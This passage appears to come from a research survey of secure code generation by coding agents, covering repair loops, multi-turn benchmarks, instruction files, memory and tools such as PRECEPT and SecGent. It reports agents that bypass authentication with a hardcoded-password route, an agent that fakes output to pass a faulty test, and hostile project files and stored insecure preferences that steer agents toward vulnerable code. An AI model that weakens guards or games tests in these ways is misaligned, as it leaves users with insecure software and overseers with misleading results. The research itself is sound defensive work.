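SCAFFOLD-CEGIS achieved a safety monotonicity rate of 100% because it discards any edit that raises the scanner's count. The plain scanner gate also scored 100%, and so would a system that rejected every edit, so the share of requested changes completed is as important as the score. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS completed 77% of them, compared with 66% when it did not learn from failures.

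The guarantee applies only to the number of critical and high-severity findings, so an edit that fixes one serious flaw and introduces another can pass. It is also limited to flaws that the scanner recognises and does not cover flaws already in the original program.

The 2.1% hidden degradation rate has no such guarantee. It is 2 chains out of 96, compared with 12 without protection, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed, but they didn't report hidden degradation for those runs. Preserving the guards is the most plausible reason for the improvement, though the change budget may also have helped.

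The anchors can also weaken over time. If the model keeps breaking an anchor and the system eventually accepts the change, the system may lower that anchor's priority or reduce it to a warning. This lets a program evolve, but enough similar requests might gradually remove a guard. Chen and colleagues used only single files and say that larger projects need separate testing.

### Loops that aim at security

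Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, tested a loop designed only to remove vulnerabilities. Five open models, now old, attempted 1,404 short tasks in eight languages. A static detector scanned each program. The model then received its earlier attempts, the types of weakness the detector had flagged, and an instruction to fix those weaknesses without changing what the program does.

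Over three rounds, the average share of secure programs rose from 70.74% to 79.43%. The first round added 6.0 points, the second 1.7 and the third 1.0. In the later rounds, about 1% to 2% of programs went from secure to insecure, some because the models undid earlier repairs.

Datta and colleagues used the same detector to supply the feedback and grade the result, and they ran no functional tests. As with PromSec, programs with better scanner scores could therefore be broken. The Reflexion results show that models can use specific feedback to satisfy a detector, but the gain in code that is both working and secure may be smaller than 8.7 points.

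A scanner can give better feedback when it checks that protections are present. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied Terraform files, which describe cloud resources such as servers and storage. The scanner, Checkov, tests for required settings such as encryption, so a deleted setting shows up as a failure. Over repeated repairs by two older models, the average share of checks that passed rose from 73% to 83%, but 13.8% of runs broke at least one check that had passed before. That figure drops to 3.3% if cases where the check still passes for another resource are excluded. Most of the broken checks came from edits that restructured the file instead of changing only the faulty part. Every run included a security instruction, so the experiment can't isolate the instruction's effect.

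### Why some loops help and others harm

More rounds of editing don't by themselves make code safer, just as agents that took more turns in LSCBench didn't secure more tasks. The goal of each round matters a great deal. In Shukla's experiment, feature requests led to four times as many vulnerabilities as security requests. Security checks are especially at risk of being removed or weakened when a model is trying to clear an error, because these checks work by making some operations fail.

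Deng and colleagues found this pattern in complete applications. In their audit, 100 vulnerabilities arose when an agent weakened a security control to fix a visible problem. In one application, the agent got around an authentication error by adding a second login route with a fixed password. The researchers replayed nine such cases with GPT-5.6 Terra, three times each. The flaw came back in 13 of 27 runs, compared with 7 when the request said that the code should be "ready for production". Asking the agent to review its changes was less effective, with the flaw returning in 11 runs. The numbers are small and each replay covers a single edit, but these are among the few results here from a 2026 model working on whole applications.

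Feedback also has to contain information about security, and compiler errors don't. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models wrote C++ from 166 sections of real requirements documents, with either a general prompt or one that asked for secure and defensive code. They then had two rounds to repair their code using compiler errors, under the same prompt. A section counted as usable if its code compiled and none of its functions was empty or a placeholder.

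| Prompt | First attempt (% usable) | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8.4 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| Secure | 7.6 | 11.7 | 13.9 |

These figures combine three of the four models; the fourth produced almost no usable code. The secure prompt led to slightly less usable code, though the difference could be due to chance. On the first attempt, it raised the share of functions with a recognisable check from 23% to 39%. But the researchers' search found no check in half of the functions whose written reasoning mentioned one. Mahmud and colleagues didn't measure whether the checks survived the repairs. Their results apply only to very small models, for which a standing security cue didn't make a compiler-driven loop more productive.

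Security also depends on whether the loop catches deleted guards. The scanner gate allowed a model to delete a guard as long as the remaining code looked harmless, whereas a missing guard is an error under both anchors and Checkov's required settings. An exploit test that stays fixed throughout the repairs would also catch the deletion, because the attack succeeds once the guard is gone.

### Requests spread over several turns

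Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, compared a single request with a conversation of three turns that leads to the same program. Their benchmark, MT-Sec, has 2,376 such conversations. In expansion, each turn adds functionality. In editing, the user changes their mind along the way, and in refactoring, the user asks for the code to be reorganised. These are some of the functional-and-secure rates, in percent:

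| Model | Single request | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 50.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 43.9 |

Much of the decline comes from code that does not work. For GPT-5 in Codex, the share of programs that worked fell from 65% to 45% in expansion, and the share of working programs that were secure fell from 77% to 65%. Broken code accounts for roughly three quarters of the drop, and reduced security for the rest.

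The difficulty lies in combining instructions that build on or change one another, not in the length of the conversation. When Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two turns with unrelated tasks, o4-mini scored 58%, about the same as with a single request (56.8%). With connected turns, its score fell to 38.7%.

They also tested where to put a security policy that describes the likely vulnerability and how to prevent it. For o4-mini in expansion, the functional-and-secure rate was 30.6% with no policy, 33.9% with the policy in the first turn, 35.5% in the last turn and 32.3% in every turn. The policy kept some effect when it appeared only in the first turn, and repeating it didn't help further. In some conversations, a model wrote the right check early on, then revised it when the policy appeared again and introduced an error. The differences are small, and the best position varied between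 models. Every position left o4-mini well below the 49.4% it achieved with a single request and no policy.

MT-Sec shows that building code over several turns is harder than writing it at once. Because it tests only the final program, it doesn't show how often secure code from the first turn became insecure by the third. The models it tests date from 2025, and every task starts from an empty project, though some involve several files.

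### A fix that doesn't last into the next session

In *PRECEPT*, the most recent test across sessions, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all with the model Qwen3.6, on short Python tasks. Each agent first wrote a working but vulnerable function, saw which security tests it had failed and tried to repair it. The repairs succeeded in 85.7% of cases. The agents later received new tasks with the same type of weakness.

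In a new session, the agents wrote working but vulnerable code in 26.7% of runs, almost the same as the 27.5% for agents that had never seen the first task. None had saved the lesson unprompted, so nothing from the repair carried over.

Staying in the same conversation helped agents only on problems similar to one they had already repaired. On a variant of the task they had just repaired, the rate of vulnerable code fell from 36.7% to 13.9%, and it was 15.4% after six unrelated tasks. On a different problem with the same type of weakness, the rate was 20.0%, compared with 18.3% for agents with no earlier repair. The agents seem to have reused a particular fix without applying the general lesson behind it. The study has only 14 task sequences and one underlying model, and it tests whether a lesson lasts rather than whether repaired code stays repaired.

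Records of real coding sessions cover whole repositories but can't isolate causes. *SWE-chat* (2026) compared Semgrep's findings before and after each commit in real users' sessions with coding agents. Commits introduced more findings than they fixed, whether people or agents had written the code. They introduced 0.47 findings per thousand lines when the agent did nearly all the work and 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. Like other Semgrep counts, these rates could be too high or too low.

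*SlopCodeBench* (2026) has part of the design that a long-term security test would need. At each stage, an agent receives a new feature request and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to build on its own past decisions. The benchmark measures code quality, not security, but adding exploit tests at every stage would show when a guard disappears and whether the agent restores it.

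## Project memory and standing instructions: cues that last across sessions

The agents that Guo and colleagues tested repeated a repaired vulnerability in the next session because none of them had written the lesson down. Putting the security cue somewhere the agent reads every session makes the cue last, but nobody has yet shown that it makes repository code safer. Optimised system prompts and learned rules worked well on short tasks, but the rules made no measurable difference in repositories. Project files that discouraged defensive checks had no consistent effect either.

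### Where a standing instruction enters the prompt

A system prompt is text that an application's developer puts before every conversation. At the start of each session, the harness also adds a project file from the repository, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to the prompt. A store of notes or rules can grow larger than a project file, so the harness usually loads only part of it. Claude Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its automatic memory, according to Anthropic.

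*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message right after the system prompt, with a preface saying that the model must follow it exactly. Codex delivers AGENTS.md in a similar way. The project's code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file. A project instruction file could therefore supply the upload server's unwritten rule, that every route must call `check_name` before `open_upload`, even to an agent that never opens `validator.py`.

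But the model may still ignore it. Anthropic calls these files "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends using a hook, a script that runs before a tool call, to block an action whatever the model decides. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, compared security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. Those controls could enforce only about 4% to 16% of the rules, depending on how closely a control had to match the rule. A permission setting can block the command `npm publish`, but no setting can determine whether a log message contains a customer's secret. Permission settings also can't enforce the rule about `check_name`, because it concerns what the code does, not which command the agent runs.

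How often agents follow these files varies widely. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared real project files with the commits that agents made under them. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and those they never followed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that, across 1,650 sessions, neither the file's length nor the instruction's position had a detectable effect on compliance, but compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code within a session. The instruction was deliberately trivial, so compliance with a rule that requires reasoning across files could decline at a different rate.

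### SecureForge: searching for a better system prompt

If a general request for secure code does too little, a longer and better one might do more. *SecureForge* searches for such a system prompt automatically, using the model's own failures:

1. **Find ordinary tasks that go wrong.** A language model turns MITRE's examples of 25 common weaknesses into harmless coding tasks that don't mention vulnerabilities. The model under test attempts them, and SecureForge keeps those that lead to code flagged by the scanner Semgrep.
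2. **Produce many variations.** A model rephrases a task *x* as a new task *x′*. SecureForge estimates how often each leads to flagged code, *p*, and moves on to the new task with probability *min(1, p(x′) / p(x))*. If the old task fails 40% of the time and the new one 20%, it moves half the time. Each rephrasing starts from the latest accepted task, so the tasks drift away from the original but remain difficult.
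3. **Improve the system prompt.** An optimiser called GEPA tries out a system prompt on these tasks. A model then reads Semgrep's findings and revises the prompt, and GEPA builds on the versions that lead to the fewest flagged programs.

On 250 new tasks, the optimised prompts reduced the rate of vulnerable code by up to 48%, with little change in how much code passed its tests. They did better than prompts that asked for secure code and said it would be scanned for security. *SecureForge* also tested them on 203 Python tasks from real coding-agent sessions, where the rate of code that was both working and secure rose by up to 13.5%.

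The cost is modest and is paid once per model. The paper gives an average of $150 for about 50 million tokens, but at its stated price of $15 per million tokens, the total would be $750.

The main limitation of *SecureForge*, which it acknowledges, is that it tests only new Python code written in a single turn. Even the tasks from real sessions are single-turn, because the researchers condensed each conversation into one self-contained request. Semgrep also both guided the optimisation and graded the result, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding the patterns Semgrep looks for. CASE-Bench showed how often such pattern checks give a different result from a real attack.

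The optimised prompts reduced almost every type of weakness, but not code injection or missing authentication. The researchers suspect that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file may not capture. An agent in a repository most needs to know the project's rules when a weakness depends on such decisions, and a system prompt written for all projects can't contain those rules.

### What an agent learns from its own failures

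Guo and colleagues wanted lessons that would last across sessions and apply to new code. They first tested how specific advice has to be. The table shows how often agents wrote working code with a given weakness for each kind of advice in the request.

| Advice | Working but vulnerable (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3 |
| All 218 secure coding practices from OWASP | 24.2 |
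| Only the relevant practices | 23.3 |
| Relevant practice restated for this kind of code | 16.7 |
| Advice written for this task | 6.9 |
| Description of the official fix | 8.1 |

One relevant OWASP practice for a cache that an attacker could fill without limit is "Validate data length." In the restated version, code that adds a caller's data to a long-lived store should limit both the number of entries and their size. This version conveys much the same knowledge but adds where to apply it, which the original leaves out. The restated version was also the most general advice to produce a statistically significant improvement.

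Notes that the agents wrote themselves were often too specific. When asked to record what they had learned from a repair, the agents did so in 28 of 36 cases. The rate of vulnerable code fell from 36.7% to 13.9% on variants of the same problem, but the improvement on other problems with the same type of weakness was small enough to be due to chance. Nearly half of the notes tied the lesson to functions or fields from the original task.

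PRECEPT, the method that Guo and colleagues built from these findings, maintains a library of principles between these two extremes. A fully developed principle names a situation in the code, a check that must hold there, and behaviour that the code must still allow. The library begins with published advice, copied word for word, and changes in repeated steps:

1. The agent attempts 507 short training tasks with the current library.
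2. Separate instances of the same model look for the cause of each failure. The library may lack a suitable principle, the agent may not have opened it, the check may have missed the problem, or the rule may have been so strict that the program rejected valid input.
3. These instances draft a revision for a whole class of code, without names or details from the training tasks.
4. The agent runs again with and without the revision. PRECEPT keeps the revision only if the results favour it and the share of working code stays close to that of an agent with no library, with a tolerance of three percentage points.

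One principle concerned redirects, in which a website sends the user to another address. The published version was so general that the agent's code redirected users to any address. After some revisions the agent wrote a check, but it accepted `//evil.com`, which a browser treats as a different site. PRECEPT classed this as a check that had missed the problem and revised the principle again.

PRECEPT's project file holds only an index to separate documents that contain the principles, and the agent opens those it considers relevant. The researchers also added a sentence to every request requiring the agent to read the relevant documents before writing code. PRECEPT thus combines a lasting file with a cue in each request, and the experiments don't measure their effects separately.

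On 129 new short Python tasks with ten attempts each, the library raised the rate at which Codex wrote code that was both functional and secure from 41.7% to 50.6%, with slightly larger gains for Claude Code and Qwen Code. All three agents ran on the same fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With the library, at least 97% of their working code was secure, compared with 80% to 82% without it. Agents also repeated a repaired weakness in 11.5% of new sessions, down from 26.7%.

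A learned principle can still be too broad. One principle that PRECEPT derived from information leaks was to fill in text templates with Python's `str.format`. Codex applied it to HTML templates that used a different placeholder format, and garbled them. The share of working code fell from 69% to 46% on the command injection tasks, where these templates appeared.

### The same library in real repositories

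Guo and colleagues then tried PRECEPT on 184 SusVibes tasks from 101 Python projects. They split the tasks by project, so no test task came from a training project. They ran Codex three times on each of 48 test tasks.

| Library | Functional (%) | Functional and secure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 6.9 |
| Published principles | 52.8 | 5.6 |
| Learned on short tasks | 52.1 | 6.9 |
| Learned on SusVibes | 53.5 | 6.9 |

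A rate of 6.9% is 10 successes in 144 runs, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, a library that made nearly all the working code secure on short tasks left about 87% of the working code insecure in this experiment.

Guo and colleagues examined 30 test tasks on which the agent's code worked but was insecure. About half required knowledge of how the particular project enforces security, such as the permission rules of Wagtail, a content management system. In another case, from the template engine Jinja, the agent followed the general principle and escaped HTML attribute values, but the attack used the attribute's name, where a space lets an attacker add a second attribute.

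The agents also made little use of the library. They never opened a principle on 10 of the 30 tasks, and they returned to one after their first edit on only 4 of the other 20. During training on SusVibes, a typical run involved 108 tool calls, compared with 9 on the short tasks, and the library supplied 0.11% of the text the model processed, compared with 5.6%. It isn't clear that this dilution caused the failure, because the agents also lacked knowledge of the projects. A token bias computed from the average of a long prompt could weaken in a similar way.

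The project-based split also made learning harder, because a lesson about one project's permission function can't help with another project, and SusVibes has fewer than two tasks per project on average. The researchers plan to give each project its own library, starting with the functions that its earlier security fixes changed, and to show the agent the relevant principles at each edit. For the upload server, such a library could list `check_name` and the routes that must call it. The plan addresses the right problem, but they haven't tested it yet.

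PRECEPT also uses a lot of compute. Each main training run on short tasks took 35,600 to 46,400 agent runs and more than ten billion input tokens. After training, reading the library roughly doubled the input tokens for each short task.

### Insecure preferences in long-term memory

A lasting instruction can also do harm. A programmer who turns off a security check while debugging might tell an assistant to remember that preference, then forget having done so. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such preferences on four chat assistants in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*. For each of 194 short tasks, they stored a preference for an insecure method, such as the outdated hash function SHA-1, and generated three programs in separate sessions. The vulnerability rate rose for every assistant in every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points.

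They also gave two of the assistants the same text in other places:

| Where the preference appeared | ChatGPT: rise in vulnerable code (points) | ChatGPT: vulnerable programs with a warning (%) | Gemini: rise in vulnerable code (points) | Gemini: vulnerable programs with a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 11.0 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| User's request | 8.3 | 67.4 | 7.0 | 57.5 |
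| System prompt | 7.4 | 39.9 | 8.0 | 42.2 |

With 300 programs in each condition, the differences in vulnerability between the three places could be partly due to chance, especially for ChatGPT. The difference in warnings is much clearer. When the preference was in memory, the assistants usually wrote the insecure code without pointing out the danger and rarely mentioned the memory.

Storing a different preference left the old one in place. When the new preference directly contradicted the old one, ChatGPT replaced the earlier entry. Gemini kept both, but its code then became about as secure as it had been with no memory.

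Chen and colleagues then stored a general request for secure code as a second memory in 57 cases where the insecure preference had made otherwise secure code vulnerable. The average vulnerability rate fell from 53% to 22% for ChatGPT and from 54% to 34% for Gemini. Putting the same sentence in the prompt instead worked better for Gemini but worse for ChatGPT. With the stored version, ChatGPT's rate of working code fell by 12 percentage points, while Gemini's hardly changed. A benign memory can counteract a harmful one, but the experiment doesn't show whether it helps without a harmful memory present.

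These results come from assistants that answered short, isolated questions, and each harmful memory named the exact mistake that the task made possible. The results fit PRECEPT's finding that specific advice affects code much more than general advice does.

### Project files that discouraged defensive checks

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) of Ruhr University Bochum looked for a similar effect in repositories. They considered an attacker who can change a project file but not the developer's request. For each of 12 weakness types, they wrote two files, one mild and one forceful, that presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering.

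Three agents attempted 36 C and C++ tasks from the benchmark SecRepoBench, with each file and with none. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source harness OpenCode with a Qwen model and with a DeepSeek model. A solution counted as secure if it compiled and did not crash on an input that had crashed the original program.

Adding the hostile file changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points. The share rose in four of the six comparisons, and the direction depended on the agent and the version. No two conditions differed by more than three tasks, and each agent attempted each task only once per condition. The researchers estimate that a difference of fewer than six tasks, or about 17 points, could be chance.

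Pooling the comparisons gives a somewhat tighter limit. In 30 of the 204 pairs of solutions to the same task, with and without a file, exactly one solution was secure. It came from the run with the file in 15 pairs and from the run without it in the other 15. A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, puts the margin of error on the average effect at 5 to 8 points. The higher figure allows for each run without a file counting in two pairs. The margin could be wider still because the three agents attempted the same tasks.

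Both explanations for the null result therefore remain possible. The study was too small to detect an average harm of a few points, or a larger harm to one agent, but an effect as large as the 35-point gap that Sun and colleagues found with insecure code is unlikely. Written advice may influence agents less than code they can copy, whether the influence is helpful or harmful, although the two studies used different tasks.

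The agents differed greatly in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the project file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it said it had left out certain checks because of the file and warned that malformed input could cause a fault. The two OpenCode agents mentioned the file mostly in their reasoning, which a developer may never read.

Recognising the file as hostile did not reliably protect the code. In 18 sessions, an agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning. In three of these sessions, the code was insecure although the run without a file had produced secure code, and in two the reverse happened. In one of the three, the DeepSeek agent decided to disregard the file and still wrote vulnerable code. The file may not have been the cause, since a second attempt without any file might have failed too. Agents mentioned the file in their final message in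 only 4 of the 18 sessions.

### The missing test of helpful rules

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) is the closest test of an ordinary, well-meant security file. Four agents worked on up to 20 small web applications with no project file, with a 278-word file of mostly secure-coding rules, or with a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri's automatic checks raised 31 alarms about the agents' code, all false. The agents produced none of the bugs being tested for even without the rules, so the experiment couldn't show that the rules helped.

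The security rules may have made Codex's code less likely to work. Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden functional tests without an instruction file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the security rules, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule required any operation a client might retry, such as a payment, to have a key that prevents it from happening twice. Codex required a key even for operations where the task had not requested one, so ordinary requests failed. This was defensible, because the file also said to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

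PRECEPT's SusVibes experiment repeated its runs and used real repositories, but it tested one small model and added an instruction to every request. No published experiment appears to have run several current agents many times on the same repository tasks under four conditions: no file, a neutral file, general security rules, and rules that name the project's own guards. The neutral file would separate the effect of the rules from the effect of having any file. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to add a benign control file and run each task at least three times.

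Such a test should also compare the effect of the same sentence in the request and in the project file. LSCBench's reminder helped most models when it was part of the request. If it helped as much in AGENTS.md, developers would have an easy safeguard that carries over to every session.

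## SCGAgent and SecGent: security guidance and tests inside the workflow

A project file can give an agent a security rule every session, but nothing checks whether the code follows it. Another approach is to make security a workflow step that produces evidence, such as a test that runs an attack. Deng and colleagues found that their agents often noted a risk and wrote the insecure code anyway, so they want an unresolved risk to block the work instead of becoming a warning or a code comment.

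SCGAgent and SecGent add security guidance and tests to a language model's workflow. Both made short functions considerably more secure, but their developers did not test them on anything longer. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar system, FALCON, added about 25 percentage points on single functions and 3 to 5 points on repository tasks.

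### SCGAgent: one guideline at a time

For *SCGAgent*, released in June 2025, Saul, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of concrete coding rules, each linked to one or more CWE types. One tells the model to convert text to numbers with `strtol`, which handles errors well, and not with `atoi`. The full list overwhelmed the model, so SCGAgent applies only the relevant rules, one at a time:

1. The model writes a draft program and a set of functional tests from the task description.
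2. It predicts which CWE types might affect the draft, and SCGAgent looks up the rules for those types.
3. For each rule, the model decides whether it is relevant and, if so, changes the code to follow it.
4. SCGAgent runs the tests on the draft and again after every change. If a test fails, the model decides whether the code or the tests are at fault, then revises the code or writes new tests. It has three attempts.

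The tests keep the security rules from breaking the program. In one task, the code had to add a user's ID to a web address. A rule about distrusting input led the model to reject IDs containing anything but letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. After a functional test failed, the model allowed a few more harmless characters. But SCGAgent never attacks the program, so its tests check only whether the program works, and it relies on the rules for security.

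On CWEval's 31 C tasks, SCGAgent raised the functional-and-secure rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 60.6% to 75.5%, while a one-sentence reminder raised it only to 61.9%. With GPT-4o and o4-mini, which like Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now outdated, SCGAgent scored 7.8 and 5.1 points lower than the reminder, apparently because those models wrote poorer tests.

In the experiments, the method was weakest at identifying the right CWE type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested about three types per program, but these included the right one only 44.8% of the time. When Saul and colleagues supplied the right type, the rate rose to 81.7%.

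### SecGent: from a request to likely weaknesses

SecGent, from October 2026, puts much more work into finding the right weakness. A request describes what a program should do and seldom mentions what could go wrong. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, found that searching the CWE catalogue with the text of the request put the right entry among the top five only 47.1% of the time. SecGent raised this to 89.1% in three steps:

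1. **Rewrite the catalogue.** Once, in advance, a language model restates 944 CWE entries in words a programmer would use. The entry for log injection, for example, now mentions user data written directly to a log.
2. **Imagine the mistake.** For each task, a model sketches an insecure version of the program and explains the flaw. The sketch doesn't have to be correct, because its purpose is to add security vocabulary to the search.
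3. **Search and rank.** SecGent finds the 20 entries closest to the request and the sketch. A model scores them three times in different orders, and SecGent keeps the five with the highest average.

### Tests that exist before the code

A testing agent reads the request and the five entries, then writes one functional test and one security test. The security test covers whichever of the five weaknesses best fits the task and can try several hostile inputs. SecGent checks that the tests are usable and freezes them. A coding agent then writes the program, guided by the same five entries but without seeing the tests.

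Each program gets a score *(f, s)*, where *f* is 1 if it passes the functional test and *s* is 1 if it passes the security test. If either is 0, the coding agent sees the error messages and can propose up to two repairs. A repair with the score *(f′, s′)* replaces the current program only if

*f′ ≥ f* and *s′ ≥ s*, and at least one of the two is strictly greater.

In one task, the program must format a message for a log. The first version copies line breaks from the message, which lets an attacker forge extra log entries, so it scores (1, 0). The repair turns line breaks into spaces, scores (1, 1) and replaces the first version. A repair that blocked the attack by rejecting every message would score (0, 1), and SecGent would discard it.

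This rule works only if the tests stay the same. If the model could rewrite a failing test, a higher score might mean either better code or an easier test. Over many rounds, it would get another chance to weaken the test with each failure. An unchanged attack test would also expose a later edit that deleted a guard, a deletion that a static-analysis gate can miss.

Freezing the tests prevents wrong ones from being corrected. In SCGAgent, forcing the code to satisfy the original tests reduced the functional-and-secure rate from 69.9% to 63.4%. Letting the model replace faulty tests raised it to 75.5%.

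SecGent discards repairs that don't improve the score, but it still keeps some bad ones. One generated test wrongly required a directory listing to include the directory's own name. The original program was correct, but the coding agent added a made-up entry to satisfy the test, and SecGent kept the change. According to CWEval's own tests, 71 of the 291 repairs that SecGent kept across all models turned a failing program into a working and secure one, while 11 did the reverse.

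### Results on CWEval

Al Mamun and Uddin tested SecGent on all 119 CWEval tasks, with five attempts at each. These are the functional-and-secure rates for three of the five models, in percent:

| Method | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 49.9 | 54.6 | 81.2 |
| Simple CWE search, plus a security instruction | 67.6 | 57.1 | 86.6 |
| AutoGen, a coder and a reviewer | 64.2 | 56.5 | 87.9 |
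| SecGent without repairs | 72.3 | 65.0 | 89.4 |
| SecGent | 77.1 | 66.2 | 92.1 |

SecGent did best with every model, but most of its gain came from the security guidance written for each task, before any test ran. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the guidance accounts for 8.2 of the 10.9 points gained, and the repairs made after testing account for the other 2.7. Those repairs did more for function than for security. In 66 of the 71 successful repairs, the program had not worked before, mostly because the guidance or an ordinary bug had broken it.

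SecGent's reported 6.2% lead over Claude Code is a relative improvement. On 48 of the tasks, Claude Code reached 87.9% when asked for secure code, and SecGent reached 93.3% with the same model. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, or 13 more successes in 240 attempts, all of which could come from three tasks. SecGent also received the CWE entries, which Claude Code didn't, so the comparison can't show whether its lead came from its procedure or from the extra information.

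With Claude Code, the security request raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working programs from 94.2% to 88.8%, compared with a request that stressed only function.

### What the extra steps cost

For one program, SecGent makes at most two model calls to write the tests, one to write the code and two to repair it. Finding the CWE entries adds about four more. Five programs for the same task share the tests and the entries, so together they need at most 17 calls, plus the roughly four for finding the entries.

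SCGAgent can need many more calls. It makes up to 9 + 8*g* calls for *g* guidelines, or 57 for six, according to a count of its steps that is not in the paper. It reaches this maximum only if the tests fail every time.

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) uses less compute because it runs no tests. It retrieves security guidelines and short code examples distilled from 704 past security fixes. Removing lines unrelated to the fix cuts the average example from about 90 lines to 17. A model writes a draft and, separately, describes the vulnerability the task could lead to. RESCUE uses both to search its collection, and the model then writes the final program with the retrieved material in its prompt. On the CodeGuard+ benchmark, this raised the functional-and-secure rate of six older models by an average of 6.3 points.

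RESCUE took about 11 seconds per task with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, roughly four times as long as writing the draft alone. With DeepSeek-V3, it took 31 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as the draft alone. These times are for single functions. In a repository, SecGent would also have to build and start the whole project for every test run, which could easily take longer than the model calls.

### Testing the preview route

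Suppose a user of the upload server asks for the preview route, and a workflow like SecGent's handles the request. The imagined insecure program opens any file name it receives, so path traversal should be among the five CWE entries. The functional test previews an ordinary upload. The security test, in simplified form, tries to read a file outside the folder:

```python
def test_preview_stays_in_folder():
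    write_file("/srv/secret.txt", "canary")
    reply = client.get("/preview?name=../secret.txt")
    assert "canary" not in reply.text
```

The coding agent passes the raw name to `open_upload`, and the program scores (1, 0). The error message shows that the secret leaked, so the agent adds a check, and SecGent keeps the repair. The test accepts either a call to `check_name` or an equivalent check that the agent writes, so a good test can make up for the agent not finding the existing guard.

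But this works only because the request names the preview route. If the user had asked for a nicer list of files, the agent might have decided halfway through to add `/preview` so that the list could show the start of each file. The frozen tests couldn't cover that route, because the testing agent wrote them before anyone had thought of it. The single security test might check whether a hostile file name can run as code on the page, which is sensible but would miss the path traversal.

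After the edit, FALCON chooses what to attack from the functions and classes that changed, so it would attack `preview`. It would have difficulty with changes that cause harm elsewhere in the code. If an agent loosened `check_name` to allow subfolders, FALCON would attack `check_name`, which opens no files, but the leak would appear in `/download`, whose code hadn't changed.

A test can cover the right route and still use the wrong attack. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 31 short tasks. Models repaired their code using one set of tests, and the code was then graded with hidden tests that included other forms of the same attacks. The more structured feedback repaired 80 programs and broke none. But some programs passed every visible test and still failed the hidden ones, so the models had no reported failure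 to repair. On 11 of the tasks, only 21 of 110 first attempts failed a visible test, and feedback produced four repairs.

The difficulty with a token-level bias is making safe code more likely than unsafe code. A workflow with tests can start from unsafe code and repair it, but the tests require decisions about which routes to attack, which attacks to try and what counts as harm. In a repository, those decisions depend on knowledge of other files and unwritten rules that the coding agent lacked when it wrote the code.

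### SecRepoBench: a harder test for these systems

Shi and Zhang say that RESCUE handles only single functions and would need changes to deal with longer code and dependencies between files. RESCUE's examples also come from other projects, so they can't include a private guard such as `check_name`. Al Mamun and Uddin likewise leave repositories to future work.

*SecRepoBench* is one possible next test for these systems. Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2026) built its 318 tasks from real memory-safety and similar flaws in 27 C and C++ repositories. In each task, the model must fill in a masked region of one function from a description that doesn't mention security. The researchers renamed a variable in each function to make memorised code less useful. A solution must pass the project's own tests and not crash on the input that exposed the original flaw.

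The best agent, OpenHands with OpenAI's o3, wrote working and secure code for 53.5% of the tasks. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but the comparison between agents and single replies is still useful:

| Model | Setup | Functional (%) | Functional and secure (%) | Secure share of working code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Single reply | 47.5 | 32.4 | 68 |
| o3 | OpenHands | 76.4 | 53.5 | 70 |
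| GPT-5 | Single reply | 54.1 | 39.3 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 79.6 | 51.3 | 64 |

Access to the repository and tools helped both models produce much more working code, but the share of it that was secure hardly changed for o3 and fell for GPT-5. The most common flaw in the best agent's working code was a missing check. For example, in a task from the spelling checker hunspell, the agent could see how the code used an index but didn't add a check that the index was smaller than the length of the word.

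Running SecGent on SecRepoBench would show whether its CWE entries and tests still help when the code belongs to a large project. The benchmark would test only part of what a repository requires, because Shen and colleagues chose only flaws that programmers had fixed in a single function, and the security test detects only crashes. Code with a missing permission check or an unguarded route like `/preview` would pass.

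### FALCON on functions and in repositories

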